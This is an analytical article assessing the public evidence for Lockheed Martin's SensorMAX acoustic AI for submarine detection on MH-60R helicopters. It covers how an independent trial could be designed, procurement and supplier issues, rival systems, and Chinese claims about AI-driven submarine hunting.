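The only public performance figure comes from Whitfield, who told Fabey that the team had expected to save roughly five minutes on the "initial detection phase" and saved seven and a half. Although Fabey's article is about RIMPAC, Whitfield was describing the first trial against a standard training target, probably the one at Resolute Hunter in 2024. The helicopter still had to land for every update then, so the figure probably doesn't measure the benefit of retraining in flight. Whitfield gave no figure for RIMPAC, saying only that the software "performed better than expected" for initial identification.

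A training target is usually a small vehicle that plays submarine-like sounds. Its sounds vary little between runs, so the runs are easy to compare. That consistency also makes the target easier to classify if the developers trained the classifier on it, and Whitfield did not say whether they had.

It is also unclear which interval the team timed. They could have started the clock when the buoys hit the water or when the target's sound first reached one of them, and stopped it at the software's alert or when the operator declared a contact. If an alert comes seven and a half minutes before an unaided operator would have declared a contact, but takes five minutes to check, the crew gains only two and a half minutes.

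Whitfield also did not say whether the figure is an average. Suppose that detection times vary from run to run with a standard deviation of six minutes, which puts about two thirds of runs within six minutes of the average. Even if the software made no difference, a single run with it would be at least seven and a half minutes faster than a single run without it nearly one time in five.

If the time saving is real, it could help crews a lot. Suppose a ship sights a periscope, the submarine dives, and a helicopter crew would normally need 20 minutes to detect it again. At 10 knots, the submarine can travel 3.3 nautical miles in any direction in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 35 square nautical miles. If the crew needed only 12.5 minutes, the circle would cover about 14 square nautical miles. If each buoy can detect the submarine within 1 km, the crew would need about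 38 buoys to cover the larger circle and 15 to cover the smaller one, ignoring gaps and overlaps.

The benefit depends heavily on the 20 minutes, which is an assumption:

| Time to detect without the software | Area the submarine could have reached | Area if detection comes 7.5 minutes sooner | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8.7 square nautical miles | 0.5 | 94% |
| 20 minutes | 35 | 14 | 61% |
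| 40 minutes | 140 | 92 | 34% |
| 60 minutes | 314 | 241 | 23% |

A submarine at 5 knots could reach only a quarter of each area, but the percentages would be the same. The example also assumes that the crew learns nothing about the submarine's position until they detect it. If the software saves time only after the sound has reached a buoy, the submarine is already within range of that buoy, and the earlier alert mainly lets the crew start tracking it sooner.

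### Faster and more effective than what?

Lockheed Martin wrote in its announcement that the exercise "proves" that helicopters with its software can detect and track threats "faster and more effectively than traditional methods". The company did not say what the traditional methods were or whether any crew used them at RIMPAC for comparison. "More effectively" could mean more submarines found, longer tracks, fewer false alarms or fewer buoys used. The claim about tracking has the least support, because the company said the software helps with identification and did not say how long any crew held contact with the submarine.

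Even a direct comparison could mislead, because the new interface handles eight buoys and the old one handles four. If each buoy independently has a 10 per cent chance of detecting the submarine in a given period, at least one buoy will detect it 34 per cent of the time with four buoys and 57 per cent of the time with eight. A crew with eight buoys would therefore find submarines sooner even if the classifier added nothing. The whole package would still be useful, but the improvement would not show that the software recognises submarines well.

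Press coverage adds no independent confirmation. UK Defence Journal (2026) attributed the claim to the company. Fabey's article quotes only company officials on the results, so its headline, which says the system "proves effective", is stronger than its evidence.

### Ready for operations now

Whitfield also told Fabey that SensorMAX is ready for real anti-submarine operations. This claim has some support, since the developers have used SensorMAX in several exercises, flown it against a real submarine and retrained it in the air.

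The crews had help from programmers travelling with the team, who Ziemba told Laird have rewritten entire operator interfaces overnight after feedback from a single flight. A destroyer on a long deployment is unlikely to have those programmers aboard. With such quick changes, a crew may also have flown with different software on successive days, so a good result with one version might not hold for the next. Nobody has published how often the software or the radio link failed, or how well crews managed without the developers nearby.

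Pentagon testers judge a system's effectiveness separately from its suitability. Effectiveness is whether a unit can do its mission with the equipment, while suitability includes reliability, safety and training. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) makes these judgments independently of the armed services. According to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), four of the 11 systems whose effectiveness it could assess that year were effective, and three of 13 were suitable. Over the previous nine years, 53 per cent were effective and 48 per cent were suitable.

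Most of those systems belong to large programmes and have little in common with SensorMAX, so the percentages are not the odds that it works. But they show that equipment often reaches an operational assessment and then falls short, which is a reason not to rely on a developer's claim that a system is ready.

### Using data from other sensors

Lockheed Martin advertises SensorMAX as working with any sensor that detects energy. In its announcement, the company said the RIMPAC demonstration would let the future fleet use "any acoustic sensor", but the missions it described there used sonobuoys dropped by one type of helicopter.

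The team never completed the live demonstration with the Wave Glider's acoustic array, which would have tested the claim. Laird still counts the ability to learn from other sensors among the programme's more significant technical findings. Whitfield's confidence in that ability is based on system checks and UNITAS data, but the company has published neither. The team also worked with Saildrone, another maker of uncrewed vessels, at RIMPAC, but Laird reports no results from that work.

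A system check can show that the software reads the array's data correctly, but not that it recognises a submarine in those data, let alone that training on them helps it recognise the same submarine through a sonobuoy. The Navy could test whether the training helps by recording one submarine through the array and the buoys at the same time. Engineers would retrain one copy of the classifier on the array's recordings and another on the buoys', leave a third unchanged, and run all three on buoy recordings from a different day. If the copy trained on the array's recordings did better than the unchanged one, the training would have helped.

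Lockheed Martin's product page includes no test results for electromagnetic or gravitational sensors. Whitfield was more modest when speaking to Laird, calling the prospect of using all sensor data to update models for every platform "very futuristic".

### What the Navy has said

No Navy statement on how SensorMAX performed appears to be public. Lockheed Martin's announcement quotes one of the company's vice presidents but no naval officer, and Fabey reports that Navy officials are not discussing immediate plans for new anti-submarine technology. Fabey writes that the software seems to fit the ideas of Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, about forces tailored to particular missions, but Caudle has not endorsed SensorMAX in any of these accounts.

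The closest thing to a Navy opinion is Whitfield's second-hand report that the Navy's sponsors asked for the RIMPAC trial. They would probably not have asked for it if they had thought the first result worthless, so the request is weak evidence in the company's favour.

Navies keep the details of submarine detection secret, so the Navy's silence is not evidence against the software. But testers can publish a verdict without revealing detection ranges. DOT&E's *AN/SQQ-89A(V)15 Integrated Undersea Warfare (USW) Combat System Suite*, a public summary of tests on the sonar of American cruisers and destroyers, reported that one version's submarine detection had met the Navy's requirements "in one test environment". A similar statement about SensorMAX would be more informative than anything now public, because it would come from independent testers and limit the result to the conditions they tested.

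### A trial that would settle the question

The Pentagon has rules for testing AI in weapons and other military equipment. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives advice on tests during development. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets requirements for operational tests, in which military users try the equipment in realistic conditions. The manual covers systems the Pentagon is acquiring. Lockheed Martin developed SensorMAX with its own money, and no public account mentions a Navy contract to buy it, so the manual probably did not apply to the flights in Hawaii. The manual is still a good guide to what a convincing trial would involve.

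The trial could start with recordings, which are cheap and allow a controlled comparison. IDA (2015), a non-profit research institute that advises the Pentagon, describes how the Navy does this for submarine sonar. A fleet operator sits at a laboratory copy of the console during playback of a real encounter between two submarines, and declares when they have detected the other boat. The laboratory can play the same encounter through different versions of the software, so the target and the water stay the same.

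An operator who has already heard a recording may remember where the submarine was. To avoid this, half of the operators could hear recordings 1 to 20 with SensorMAX and 21 to 40 without it, while the other half did the reverse. The submarine tests that IDA describes could process only one sonar array at a time, but a test of SensorMAX would need to play all eight buoys together because the company's claims include managing eight feeds.

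The operators should range from newly qualified to very experienced. Software meant to preserve retiring experts' skill might help beginners a great deal and experts not at all, and an overall average would hide the difference. The testers would also want to separate the effect of the classifier from that of the extra buoys. They can do both by planning in advance to test all eight combinations of software on or off, four or eight feeds, and a beginner or an expert. Four runs of each combination make 32, and every comparison uses all of them, 16 on each side. Starting from one baseline and changing one thing at a time would take 64 runs for the same precision. Statisticians call this approach design of experiments, and DOT&E recommends it for getting the most information from scarce test resources.

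At least half of the recordings should contain no submarine, and the operators should not know which ones, so that the trial measures false alarms as well as misses. The manual calls for measuring both precision, the share of alerts that are correct, and recall, the share of submarines found.

The recordings must also be new to the software. To guard against data leakage, testers following the manual keep an independent set of data that the developers never see and that shares nothing with the training material. This set must include both familiar and unfamiliar examples.

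The Navy has already run a trial that lacked unfamiliar examples. Knifefish is an uncrewed underwater vehicle that hunts for mines, and machine-learning software analyses its sonar data after each mission. In 2019 Navy operators ran 12 missions with it near the entrance to Boston harbour. According to DOT&E's *Knifefish UUV* (2019), the waters resembled those where the developers had tuned the software, and the targets were mine types used in development. The testers therefore could not judge how well Knifefish would work in new waters, or whether it could tell mines from harmless objects that look like them. A test of SensorMAX should include submarines, buoys and waters absent from its training data, along with ships and whales that are easy to mistake for a submarine.

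Suitable submarines may be hard to find. In a 2020 review of the sonar on cruisers and destroyers, DOT&E wrote that one version had not been tested against midget submarines and coastal diesel boats because the Navy had no realistic stand-in for them.

Recordings can't show where a crew would lay its next buoys, or whether the radio link would hold, so some of the trial has to happen at sea. The testers could draw lots to decide which flights use the software, so that those flights don't all fall on calm days. The submarine's captain should be free to change speed and depth, and on some flights there should be no submarine. Afterwards, analysts would compare the submarine's logged track with the contacts the crew declared, which is the only reliable way to count misses. Analysts ashore have done similar work for the Navy's surface ships, replaying sonar recordings to find submarines the operators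 missed.

Retraining complicates the trial because the software changes while it is under test. The manual requires test plans to state how often models are trained, including during the test, and to track the versions. The testers could let ground operators retrain the classifier as they normally would, but score each version only on sounds that arrive after its update. The manual also warns that training twice on the same data can produce different models. Repeating some of the retraining in a laboratory would show how much the results vary.

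The testers need to choose their measures before the first run, or someone could later pick whichever one looks best. Reasonable choices are the time to a correct contact, the share of runs that produce one, false contacts per hour and the crew's workload. The testers also need to decide how to count runs in which the crew never finds the submarine. Suppose that crews without the software find it in all ten runs, after 14 minutes on average, and crews with the software find it in only six of ten, after eight minutes on average. If the testers average only the successful runs, the software appears to save six minutes, even though crews using it miss the submarine far more often.

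### How many runs are enough

Even if crews using SensorMAX found the submarine in ten runs out of ten, testers who want 95 per cent confidence couldn't rule out a miss rate of up to 26 per cent. If the true miss rate were 26 per cent, the chance of no misses in ten independent runs would be 0.74 to the power of ten, or about 5 per cent.

| Independent runs with no misses | Highest true miss rate still plausible, at 95% confidence |
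|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A single miss in 30 runs would raise the limit from 10 to about 15 per cent. The runs also have to be independent. Ten detections of the same submarine on one afternoon, in the same water and through the same few buoys, provide much less evidence than ten on different days. If a four-hour flight provides two reasonably independent runs, 30 runs take 15 flights and 60 flying hours, and the Navy has to supply a submarine for most of them. Replaying recordings is much cheaper, but 30 excerpts from one encounter would not count as 30 independent runs.

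A time saving is easier to establish than a low miss rate. Assume again that detection times have a standard deviation of six minutes, and that the average saving is seven and a half. With ten runs using the software and ten without it, the 95 per cent range for the true saving is about 2 to 13 minutes, which is enough to conclude that the software helps. With 30 runs of each kind, the range narrows to about 4 to 11 minutes. A fairly small trial could therefore confirm Whitfield's figure for one kind of target, but it would not settle how often the software misses a submarine altogether.

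### What an exercise can show

The developers have a good argument for taking unfinished equipment to sea. Whitfield told Laird that industry needs more chances to bring something "50 percent ready" to an exercise and find out what breaks. In Whitfield's view, a company learns more from a single RIMPAC than from years of writing requirements. SensorMAX's history supports this. The exercise in May showed that the network was inadequate, and the team fixed the problem in time for RIMPAC. The team would have had trouble reproducing a real helicopter's computer, a moving radio link and a crew with other work to do in a laboratory.

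An exercise can show that the equipment works with a particular aircraft, that crews can use it and that updates get through. It is less suited to measuring how often the software is wrong. The organisers plan the schedule around training, and safety rules may restrict what the submarine can do. Crews often know that a submarine is in the area, so they look harder than they would on a routine patrol. Companies also seldom issue press releases about prototypes that failed, so the public record makes the results of such events look better overall than they were.

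Relying on exercises alone passes the risk on to the fleet. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, warned in January 2026 that when operational tests of new vessels come late, sailors may first learn during exercises or early deployments what the vessels can and cannot do. Tests of sonar software have also come late. The Navy began installing two new versions of its submarine sonar software, also from Lockheed Martin, in August 2019 and November 2020. DOT&E's *Acoustic Rapid Commercial-off-the-Shelf Insertion (A-RCI)* (2022) reported that the office still did not have enough data for even a preliminary assessment of either. The Navy had cancelled one test, in waters crowded with ships, because the submarine was needed for a higher-priority task.

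An exercise can still include a proper test if the testers plan it beforehand. DOT&E reported that in 2015 Navy testers ran part of the formal trial of the destroyers' sonar alongside two fleet events, one of which included searches for a diesel submarine, under a test plan that DOT&E had approved. The submarine sonar programme also got useful data from a two-day exercise with an ally's diesel submarine, and DOT&E advised the Navy to look into combining tests with fleet operations.

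Some of this may still be possible for RIMPAC 2026. If the Navy kept the raw sound from the buoys, it could play the recordings to operators who were not at the exercise, some with SensorMAX and some without, and find out how long crews take unaided. For a fair comparison, it would have to use the version of the classifier from before the first flight, because the ground operators retrained later versions on sounds from those recordings.

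## From demonstration to fleet use

No contract for SensorMAX or decision to put it into service appears to have become public by early December 2026. Navy officials were not discussing immediate plans in August, though Fabey notes that the Navy wants to field AI equipment faster than its traditional processes allow. The Navy is still buying the helicopter itself. Morningstar's *Lockheed Martin Unit Wins $1.8 Billion Navy Contract* (2026) reports an order for 25 MH-60Rs in a special configuration for the Coast Guard but does not mention the software.

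### What the Navy would have to do first

Naval staff would start with a requirement, a formal statement of what the equipment must do, written specifically enough to test. It might call for finding a submarine of a given loudness within a set time, with no more than a set number of false alarms an hour.

The purchase then needs a line in the budget. Planning for each budget begins long before the US fiscal year starts on 1 October. The 2027 request predates the RIMPAC flights, so the next regular opportunity is the 2028 budget, with money from October 2027 at the earliest. If Congress passes that budget late, it usually funds the government with a stopgap law, which generally bars the Pentagon from starting new programmes. The Navy can sometimes move smaller sums sooner.

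Engineers also have to fit the software into the helicopter. Whitfield told Laird that an MH-60R carries 106 boxes of equipment from 52 companies, and that a new program must not delay or corrupt the data they exchange. Lockheed Martin says the Navy releases technology upgrades to MH-60R operators every other year. The Department of War's *Contracts for May 21, 2026* (2026) lists a $54.1 million order to the company for one of these upgrades, System Configuration 28. The Navy placed the order about five weeks before RIMPAC began, and the order's public description does not mention SensorMAX. The Navy could still add the software to this upgrade or leave it for a later one.

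Other upgrades to the same helicopter give an idea of the pace:

| Upgrade | Start | Planned end | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic detector | First subcontract, November 2020 | Last delivery under the 2024 order, May 2026 | 5 years 6 months |
| System Configuration 26 | Order, April 2024 | About January 2027 | 2 years 9 months |
| System Configuration 28 | Order, May 2026 | October 2028 | 2 years 5 months |
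| New radar data processor | Order, May 2026 | April 2031 | 4 years 11 months |

The dates for System Configuration 26 come from HigherGov, a website that tracks federal contracts, and the radar dates come from HeliHub's *LockMart awarded contract for $99M for MH-60R radar refresh* (2026). If money for SensorMAX arrived in October 2027 and the work took as long as System Configuration 28, the software would reach the fleet in about March 2030.

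The magnetic detector is the closest precedent because it also helps crews hunt submarines. Shephard Media (2020) reported that the first phase would cover six helicopters. A Navy upgrade in early 2024 allowed MH-60Rs to accept the detector, and an order that September covered 20 kits for Australia, six for the US Navy and two for its reserve to evaluate. The Navy has since bought 24 more, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy orders 24 digital magnetic anomaly detection (DMAD) kits* (2026). Even if all 24 are for American aircraft, the two orders would equip 32 of the Navy's MH-60Rs, a small part of the fleet. SensorMAX could spread faster because it needs no new sensor, but the company has not said whether each helicopter would need an extra processor.

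Before the software connects to Navy networks, an official has to accept the security risk. Reviewers normally examine a particular version of a program, which doesn't suit a classifier that changes two or three times in a flight. A useful approval would cover how the classifier is updated, including what the file may contain, who may send it and which checks it must pass. Lockheed Martin supplies SensorMAX in containers, which package a program with the supporting software it needs. Reviewers could approve the container once and let only the small classifier file change, provided the helicopter rejects anything else.

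The Navy would then need people to run the system. At the exercises, the company's programmers were present. Staffing one ground post for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, so ten posts would take about 50. They would all need to know how to label unfamiliar sounds correctly, a skill the Navy is already losing. Ships could share posts, but a distant ground station depends on a good radio link.

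### The dispute over speed

Lockheed Martin paid for SensorMAX itself instead of waiting for a programme of record, which has its own place in the Pentagon's budget plans. "We were able to move much, much faster," Whitfield told Laird. The team did not have to settle a detailed specification first or negotiate a contract change whenever an exercise revealed a fault. The team went from the first test against a training target to RIMPAC in about two years, compared with the five to seven years Laird gives for the traditional acquisition cycle.

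The company paid for part of this work, and the Navy contributed helicopters and crews. Whitfield also credits Rear Admiral Max McCoy with giving the team access to operators and other resources. Another company with equally good software but without that access could not have moved as quickly.

Ziemba complained that the Navy sends a capability proven against live targets back into the Future Years Defense Program, the Pentagon's rolling five-year spending plan. Whitfield added that contract approval alone can take years, and that a small firm can hardly afford to enter the market without a bigger partner. Whitfield pointed to two better models: Special Operations Command, which runs its own purchasing, and microlending, where small sums are quick to approve.

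Their case is strong where the delay comes only from the budget calendar. Waiting the 15 months between RIMPAC and the first 2028 money will not by itself show how often the software misses a submarine. But calling the software "proven" assumes the result of an independent trial that nobody has reported. The Navy could run one during those 15 months, since 30 runs at sea would take only about 60 flying hours, and have the results by the time the money arrives.

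The Navy is already moving AI into use faster on its destroyers. Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026) reports that the Navy gave the American company Applied Intuition a production contract for software that recognises vessels in pictures from cameras and infrared sensors. An earlier Navy prototype programme had collected thousands of hours of data for training such models. Ships will receive new versions by radio without returning to port. Starting with five destroyers limits the harm a mistake can do, and the Navy could likewise begin with one helicopter squadron. Mistakes would be harder to catch on a helicopter, though, because its crew cannot see a deep submarine, whereas a sailor can often check the software's label for a ship by looking out of the window.

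### Competition and dependence on one supplier

A slower purchase also gives the Navy time to compare products. It has few alternatives to Lockheed Martin for work on this helicopter, and it did not seek competing bids for System Configuration 28. In the Navy's award notice, reproduced in Govly's *Award for System Configuration (SC) 28 Fleet Release for MH-60R/S Aircraft* (2026), officials call the company the only source with the necessary knowledge, equipment and data. They add that the government does not intend to pay to qualify another firm because that would require substantial investment.

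Lockheed Martin also holds a contract, signed in September 2025, for technical analysis, integration support and "requirements development" on the MH-60R, according to SAM Daily's *Award of new Indefinite Delivery / Indefinite Quantity (IDIQ) contract* (2025). Nothing public links that contract to SensorMAX, but a company that helps the Navy decide what its helicopter needs has a commercial interest in the answer if it also sells a product that might meet the need. Naval staff should write the requirement for acoustic AI without Lockheed Martin's help, or at least have someone outside the company review it.

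The company's position became stronger in 2026. In July, it agreed to pay $3.45 billion for Ultra Maritime, which makes sonobuoys, including the DIFAR buoy (Lockheed Martin, 2026). *Lockheed Martin completes acquisition of Ultra Maritime business* (Singsit, 2026) reported that the purchase was complete by late October. Lockheed Martin now builds the helicopter, integrates its electronics, makes sonobuoys for it and offers software to interpret their sound. This could improve the product, since engineers can match the classifier to the buoy's quirks. It could also leave a rival developer dependent on Lockheed Martin for technical details of the equipment.

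Whitfield denies that the company wants to lock customers in, and the team did use other firms' radios and uncrewed vessels. But the Navy's freedom to change supplier will depend on the contract. Under American defence procurement rules, the government normally gets only restricted rights to noncommercial software a company has developed entirely at its own expense. So although private funding made development faster, it probably also left Lockheed Martin in a better bargaining position.

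The recordings and labels may be worth more to the Navy than the program. SensorMAX probably has a large fixed model, and if so, an archive of the features it computes would be almost useless to another supplier. But if the Navy keeps the raw sound and owns the labels, it can give both to a competitor and test the two products on recordings that neither has used.

### Would the TALON upgrade make room for it?

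On 19 August 2026, two weeks after Lockheed Martin's announcement, the Navy named the companies it had chosen for a larger overhaul of the helicopter. *Navy advances MH-60 modernization, identifies industry performers for TALON prototype project* (Coughlan, 2026) describes a joint effort with the Royal Australian Navy to replace obsolete electronics and keep the aircraft flying until about 2050. TALON stands for Tailorable Architecture Leveraging Open-systems. *US And Australia Press Ahead With TALON Seahawk Upgrades* (Navy Leaders, 2026) counts up to 526 American MH-60s, including the MH-60S, and 23 Australian MH-60Rs. The Australian fleet is due to grow to 36.

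In an open design, engineers document the connections between parts so that a company can replace one part without redesigning those connected to it. In a sonar system, the receiver could output the buoys' signals in one known format, and the operator's display could accept labels in another. The Navy could then replace SensorMAX with a rival's classifier, or run both on the same sound and compare them. *Avionics Architecture Team (AAT)*, a page from NAVAIR, the command that buys the Navy's aircraft, cites more competition and less dependence on proprietary technology as reasons for such designs.

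SensorMAX would probably suit an open design, because containers can run on different computers. It would need access to the buoys' detailed signals, because it would have nothing to classify if it received only finished contacts. It would also need spare computing power and a secure path for updates. The published plans aren't yet that detailed. The first phase covers preliminary designs for the electronics needed for safe flight and for a "digital backbone", presumably the network that links the helicopter's computers. The second phase covers prototypes.

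Sonar software belongs to the mission system. The Navy's request for information (SAM Daily, 2025) included mission systems in the modernisation, but the Navy has not announced when it would update the acoustic software. Whatever the timing, keeping flight-critical programs separate would let engineers install a new classifier without rechecking that the helicopter is safe to fly.

Lockheed Martin also has a large role in TALON. The Navy chose it to design the physical integration for the MH-60R, and chose both it and Rockwell Collins for the architecture of the flight-critical electronics. The company may therefore help design the connections that competitors' software will use. The Navy picked Technology Security Associates to help check how open the result is. None of these firms had a formal contract at the time of the announcement, so a helicopter squadron that wants acoustic AI before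 2030 would do better with one of the regular upgrades.

Lockheed Martin already works to a faster schedule on ships. When it delivered a new version of the Navy's ship combat software in May, it announced the start of updates and certifications every six months (Lockheed Martin, 2026). A similar schedule for the MH-60R would allow new software to enter service four times as often as it can now.

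### Other places to put acoustic AI

A navy could also run acoustic AI on the seabed, on patrol aircraft or aboard underwater drones. Ultra Maritime and the American defence company Anduril tested the seabed option at Lanternfish, a 2026 US Navy exercise with British and Australian participation. They paired Ultra's Sea Spear, a passive sonar that crewed or uncrewed craft can lay, with Anduril's Seabed Sentry. According to the companies' accounts, reproduced in Naval News' *Ultra Maritime, Anduril Track UUV Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise*, Sea Spear passed its tracks to Seabed Sentry, and Anduril's software sent them to the Navy's command system. An operator saw them there within seconds, without anyone having to relay the alert by hand.

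The companies say Sea Spear "consistently" detected, tracked and classified its targets, but they don't give the number of runs or false alarms. The targets were medium and large underwater drones in a port-protection scenario, not submarines. In Seapower's 23 July version of its account, *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026), Anduril argues that finding small drones takes a different mix of sensors and faster processing than finding submarines. By the same reasoning, success against drones is weak evidence that the system would find a submarine in the open ocean. Yet that is one of its intended uses, and Naval Today's *Anduril, Ultra Maritime to collaborate on ‘groundbreaking’ autonomous ocean sensing tech* gives better submarine detection as the purpose of the partnership.

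Ultra Maritime also combined Sea Spear with a new active sonobuoy, the SSQ-125B, at the exercise. Sea Spear first picked up the drones' sound, and the buoy's pings then fixed their positions. A crew could use the same sequence against submarines.

The nearest alternative to SensorMAX is a project of AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2023 the three defence ministers announced that common AI algorithms would process data from each country's sonobuoys on systems including the P-8A, a patrol aircraft that all three fly. Pooling recordings could help a great deal, because classifiers for merchant ships improve more with recordings of additional vessels than with additional hours of the same ones. It could also expose the algorithms to more kinds of buoy and more seas. The partners do not appear to have published any measure of how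 well the algorithms work. Majumdar reports in *Australia, US test undersea unmanned and communications capabilities* that their public trials at RIMPAC 2026 involved underwater vehicles and a device that relays messages by sound.

The German defence company Helsing unveiled its acoustic software, Lura, in May 2025. Gosselin-Malo (2025) reports in *AI company Helsing unveils swarming underwater surveillance drones* that Lura processes data from the company's SG-1 Fathom drones, which are meant to work in groups. Many drones can watch a wide area without occupying a crew, but a navy has to recover and maintain them, and a submerged drone cannot send much data by radio. A launch announcement is much weaker evidence than a flight against a real submarine.

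| System | Sensor and platform | Target | Who reports the result | Public status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SensorMAX | Sonobuoys, MH-60R | A submarine | Lockheed Martin | Flown at RIMPAC 2026; no known purchase |
| Sea Spear with Seabed Sentry | Passive sonar, seabed | Underwater drones | Ultra Maritime and Anduril | Demonstrated at Lanternfish 2026; Sea Spear's maker now belongs to Lockheed Martin |
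| AUKUS algorithms | Sonobuoys, P-8A | Submarines, as intended | No published result found | Governments announced the work in 2023 |
| Lura | Acoustic sensors, SG-1 Fathom drones | Ships and submarines, as intended | Helsing announced the product | Unveiled in May 2025 |

The platforms would often complement one another. A seabed system can listen for far longer than a sonobuoy's eight hours, but it stays in one place. A helicopter can follow a submarine if its crew first learns from another source where to look, and seabed sensors could supply that position.

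The AUKUS algorithms and SensorMAX both interpret sonobuoy sound, so testers could compare them on the same submarine recordings. The Navy would then know whether it needs to buy SensorMAX for its helicopters or could adapt the AUKUS algorithms, which its patrol aircraft may already have.

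## What faster recognition means for submarines

A navy can find submarines more easily by hearing fainter sounds, more quickly recognising the sounds its sensors already pick up, or covering more ocean. The public evidence for SensorMAX is mainly about recognition, because the only performance figure is Whitfield's saving of seven and a half minutes.

Faster recognition can still reduce submarines' protection. Sidharth Kaushal, a naval specialist at the British think tank RUSI, argued in its *Transparent Sea* (2024) that submarine hunters have enough good sensors, but that the data is too plentiful and messy for a human mind to sort. Software might catch a submarine that now escapes because the operator was watching another display, but it makes no difference to one too quiet for the buoy to register.

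If each buoy can detect a submarine within 1 km, eight feeds cover about 25 square kilometres, compared with about 13 for four. A 6 dB gain in sensitivity would add more coverage than doubling the number of buoys, because under spherical spreading it doubles each buoy's range and so quadruples the area it covers. Recognition software could extend coverage much further if it let a few people ashore supervise hundreds of sensors. Lockheed Martin has not shown SensorMAX working on that scale, and a navy would first need to have hundreds of sensors in the water.

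### The study behind the 5 per cent headline

*AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* (Chen, 2025) reported a much bolder claim from China a year before RIMPAC. It described a study that a team led by Meng Hao, a senior engineer at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, had published that August in *Electronics Optics & Control*. The team's system combines data from helicopter-dropped sonobuoys, other underwater sensors and radar with the temperature and salt content of the water. It then selects where to search next and how to respond when the submarine manoeuvres. Meng's system comes closer to directing the whole hunt than SensorMAX, which labels sounds for a crew.

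The 5 per cent comes from computer simulations. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) reports that the system located its target in about 95 per cent of cases and could respond to zigzags, decoys and drones. Press accounts differ on what the remaining 5 per cent means. Chen describes it as the chance of escaping both detection and attack, while heise's *Only 5 percent chance of escape* treats it as a submarine's chance of surviving once the AI has found it. Army Recognition's *China Claims Artificial Intelligence Breakthrough Threatening the Stealth of US Nuclear Submarines* (2025) calls the 95 per cent a success rate for identifying targets. The difference is large, because if searchers located 95 per cent of submarines but sank only half of those, more than half of all submarines would survive.

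DW, heise and Army Recognition do not report the number of sensors, their range, the size of the search area or the loudness of the simulated submarine, though these assumptions could largely determine the result. If every run began with the submarine inside a dense field of sensors, the 95 per cent figure would apply only to submarines that enter such a field. If sensors covered a tenth of the water where a submarine might be, and it was equally likely to be anywhere in that water, the overall chance of finding it would be 9.5 per cent.

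Edward Black and Kaushal made a similar objection in October 2025, Asia Times reported. They argued that the claimed result would need many connected layers of active and passive sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on the target vessels' signatures. They saw no proof that China had developed and tested the necessary sensors and undersea communications to that extent. Paul Schmitt, who is affiliated with the US Naval War College, told DW that AI could make submarine hunting more successful but that a fully networked system currently seemed optimistic. DW also raised the possibility of psychological warfare. Even sincere research can help a government that wants to keep foreign submarines away.

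Another Chinese simulation, in *Probabilistic perception-based TS-DQN decision-making for autonomous USV submarine search*, produced a far lower figure. An uncrewed surface boat that learnt by trial and error where to look for a submarine succeeded in 38.85 per cent of runs, about 18 times as often as the next-best method. One boat is a much weaker searcher than a network, so the result does not contradict Meng's, but it shows how much a success rate depends on the scenario. Liu and Nian's *On Influencing Factors of Anti-submarine Effectiveness of Sonar Buoys* (2025) found in simulations that buoy layout and ocean currents both affect how well a search works.

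### What China has taken to sea

No sea trial of Meng's system appears to be public, but China is working on the kind of network the system would need. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, describes a plan called Transparent Ocean with five layers: cabled sensors on the seabed, relay buoys, ships and aircraft, satellites, and AI that fuses their data. Horowitz judges that Transparent Ocean is still in research and prototyping.

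In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer (2025) describe an August 2025 exercise near Vladivostok as an early demonstration of this kind of data sharing. Chinese and Russian forces linked their communications during anti-submarine drills and shared tracks and ocean data in real time. The exercise is evidence that the two navies can exchange information, but it doesn't show how many submarines they found or missed.

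Other Chinese groups are working on the sensors. Horowitz cites researchers who tested a quantum magnetometer, a very sensitive magnetic detector, on a drone. Greater sensitivity adds little range, because a submarine's magnetic disturbance weakens roughly with the cube of distance. Detecting it ten times farther away takes an instrument about a thousand times as sensitive, and the signal must still stand out from the Earth's own magnetic noise. Morris reports in *China reportedly has made a breakthrough that could threaten American submarines* that researchers at Harbin Engineering University used data from a 2020 expedition to simulate a way to judge the depth of a sound source in the Arctic. Knowing the depth would help a classifier, because a sound from 200 metres down can't come from a surface ship.

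In a statement for the same commission, Erickson (2026) calls Chinese submarine hunting uneven but improving. China is building layers of detection inside the First Island Chain, the line of islands that runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines and beyond. Its abilities outside that line remain much more limited.

### The argument that submarines will lose their cover

Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) made the best-known forecast of how exposed submarines will become in *Transparent Oceans?*, a study for the Australian National University. They treated a submarine as an anomaly in the water that many kinds of sensor might detect, and concluded that the oceans are "at least likely" to become transparent by the 2050s in most circumstances. Navies keep submarines for decades, so boats now under construction could still be on patrol then.

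This argument is strong largely because many weak sensors can be reliable together. A single cheap sensor with a 3 per cent chance of detecting a passing submarine is nearly useless. But if a submarine passes 100 of them, and each has an independent 3 per cent chance, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one will detect it. The submarine's designers also have to suppress its sound, magnetism, wake and heat, because any one of these can give it away.

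David Stupples expects the change sooner. In a 2025 article published by City St George's, a London university, he argues that by the 2030s the oceans may be as transparent to sensors as radar made the skies in the twentieth century. In the UK Defence Journal version, ships, aircraft and uncrewed boats would use many transmitters and receivers together. A ping from one transmitter strikes the submarine, and receivers elsewhere pick up the echo. If the sound takes eight seconds to get from the transmitter to the submarine and on to a receiver, it has travelled 12 km, which places the submarine on an ellipse with the transmitter and receiver at its focal points. More receivers give more ellipses, and the submarine is where they all cross. Its crew can hear the ping but not the receivers, so they can't easily tell which way to escape.

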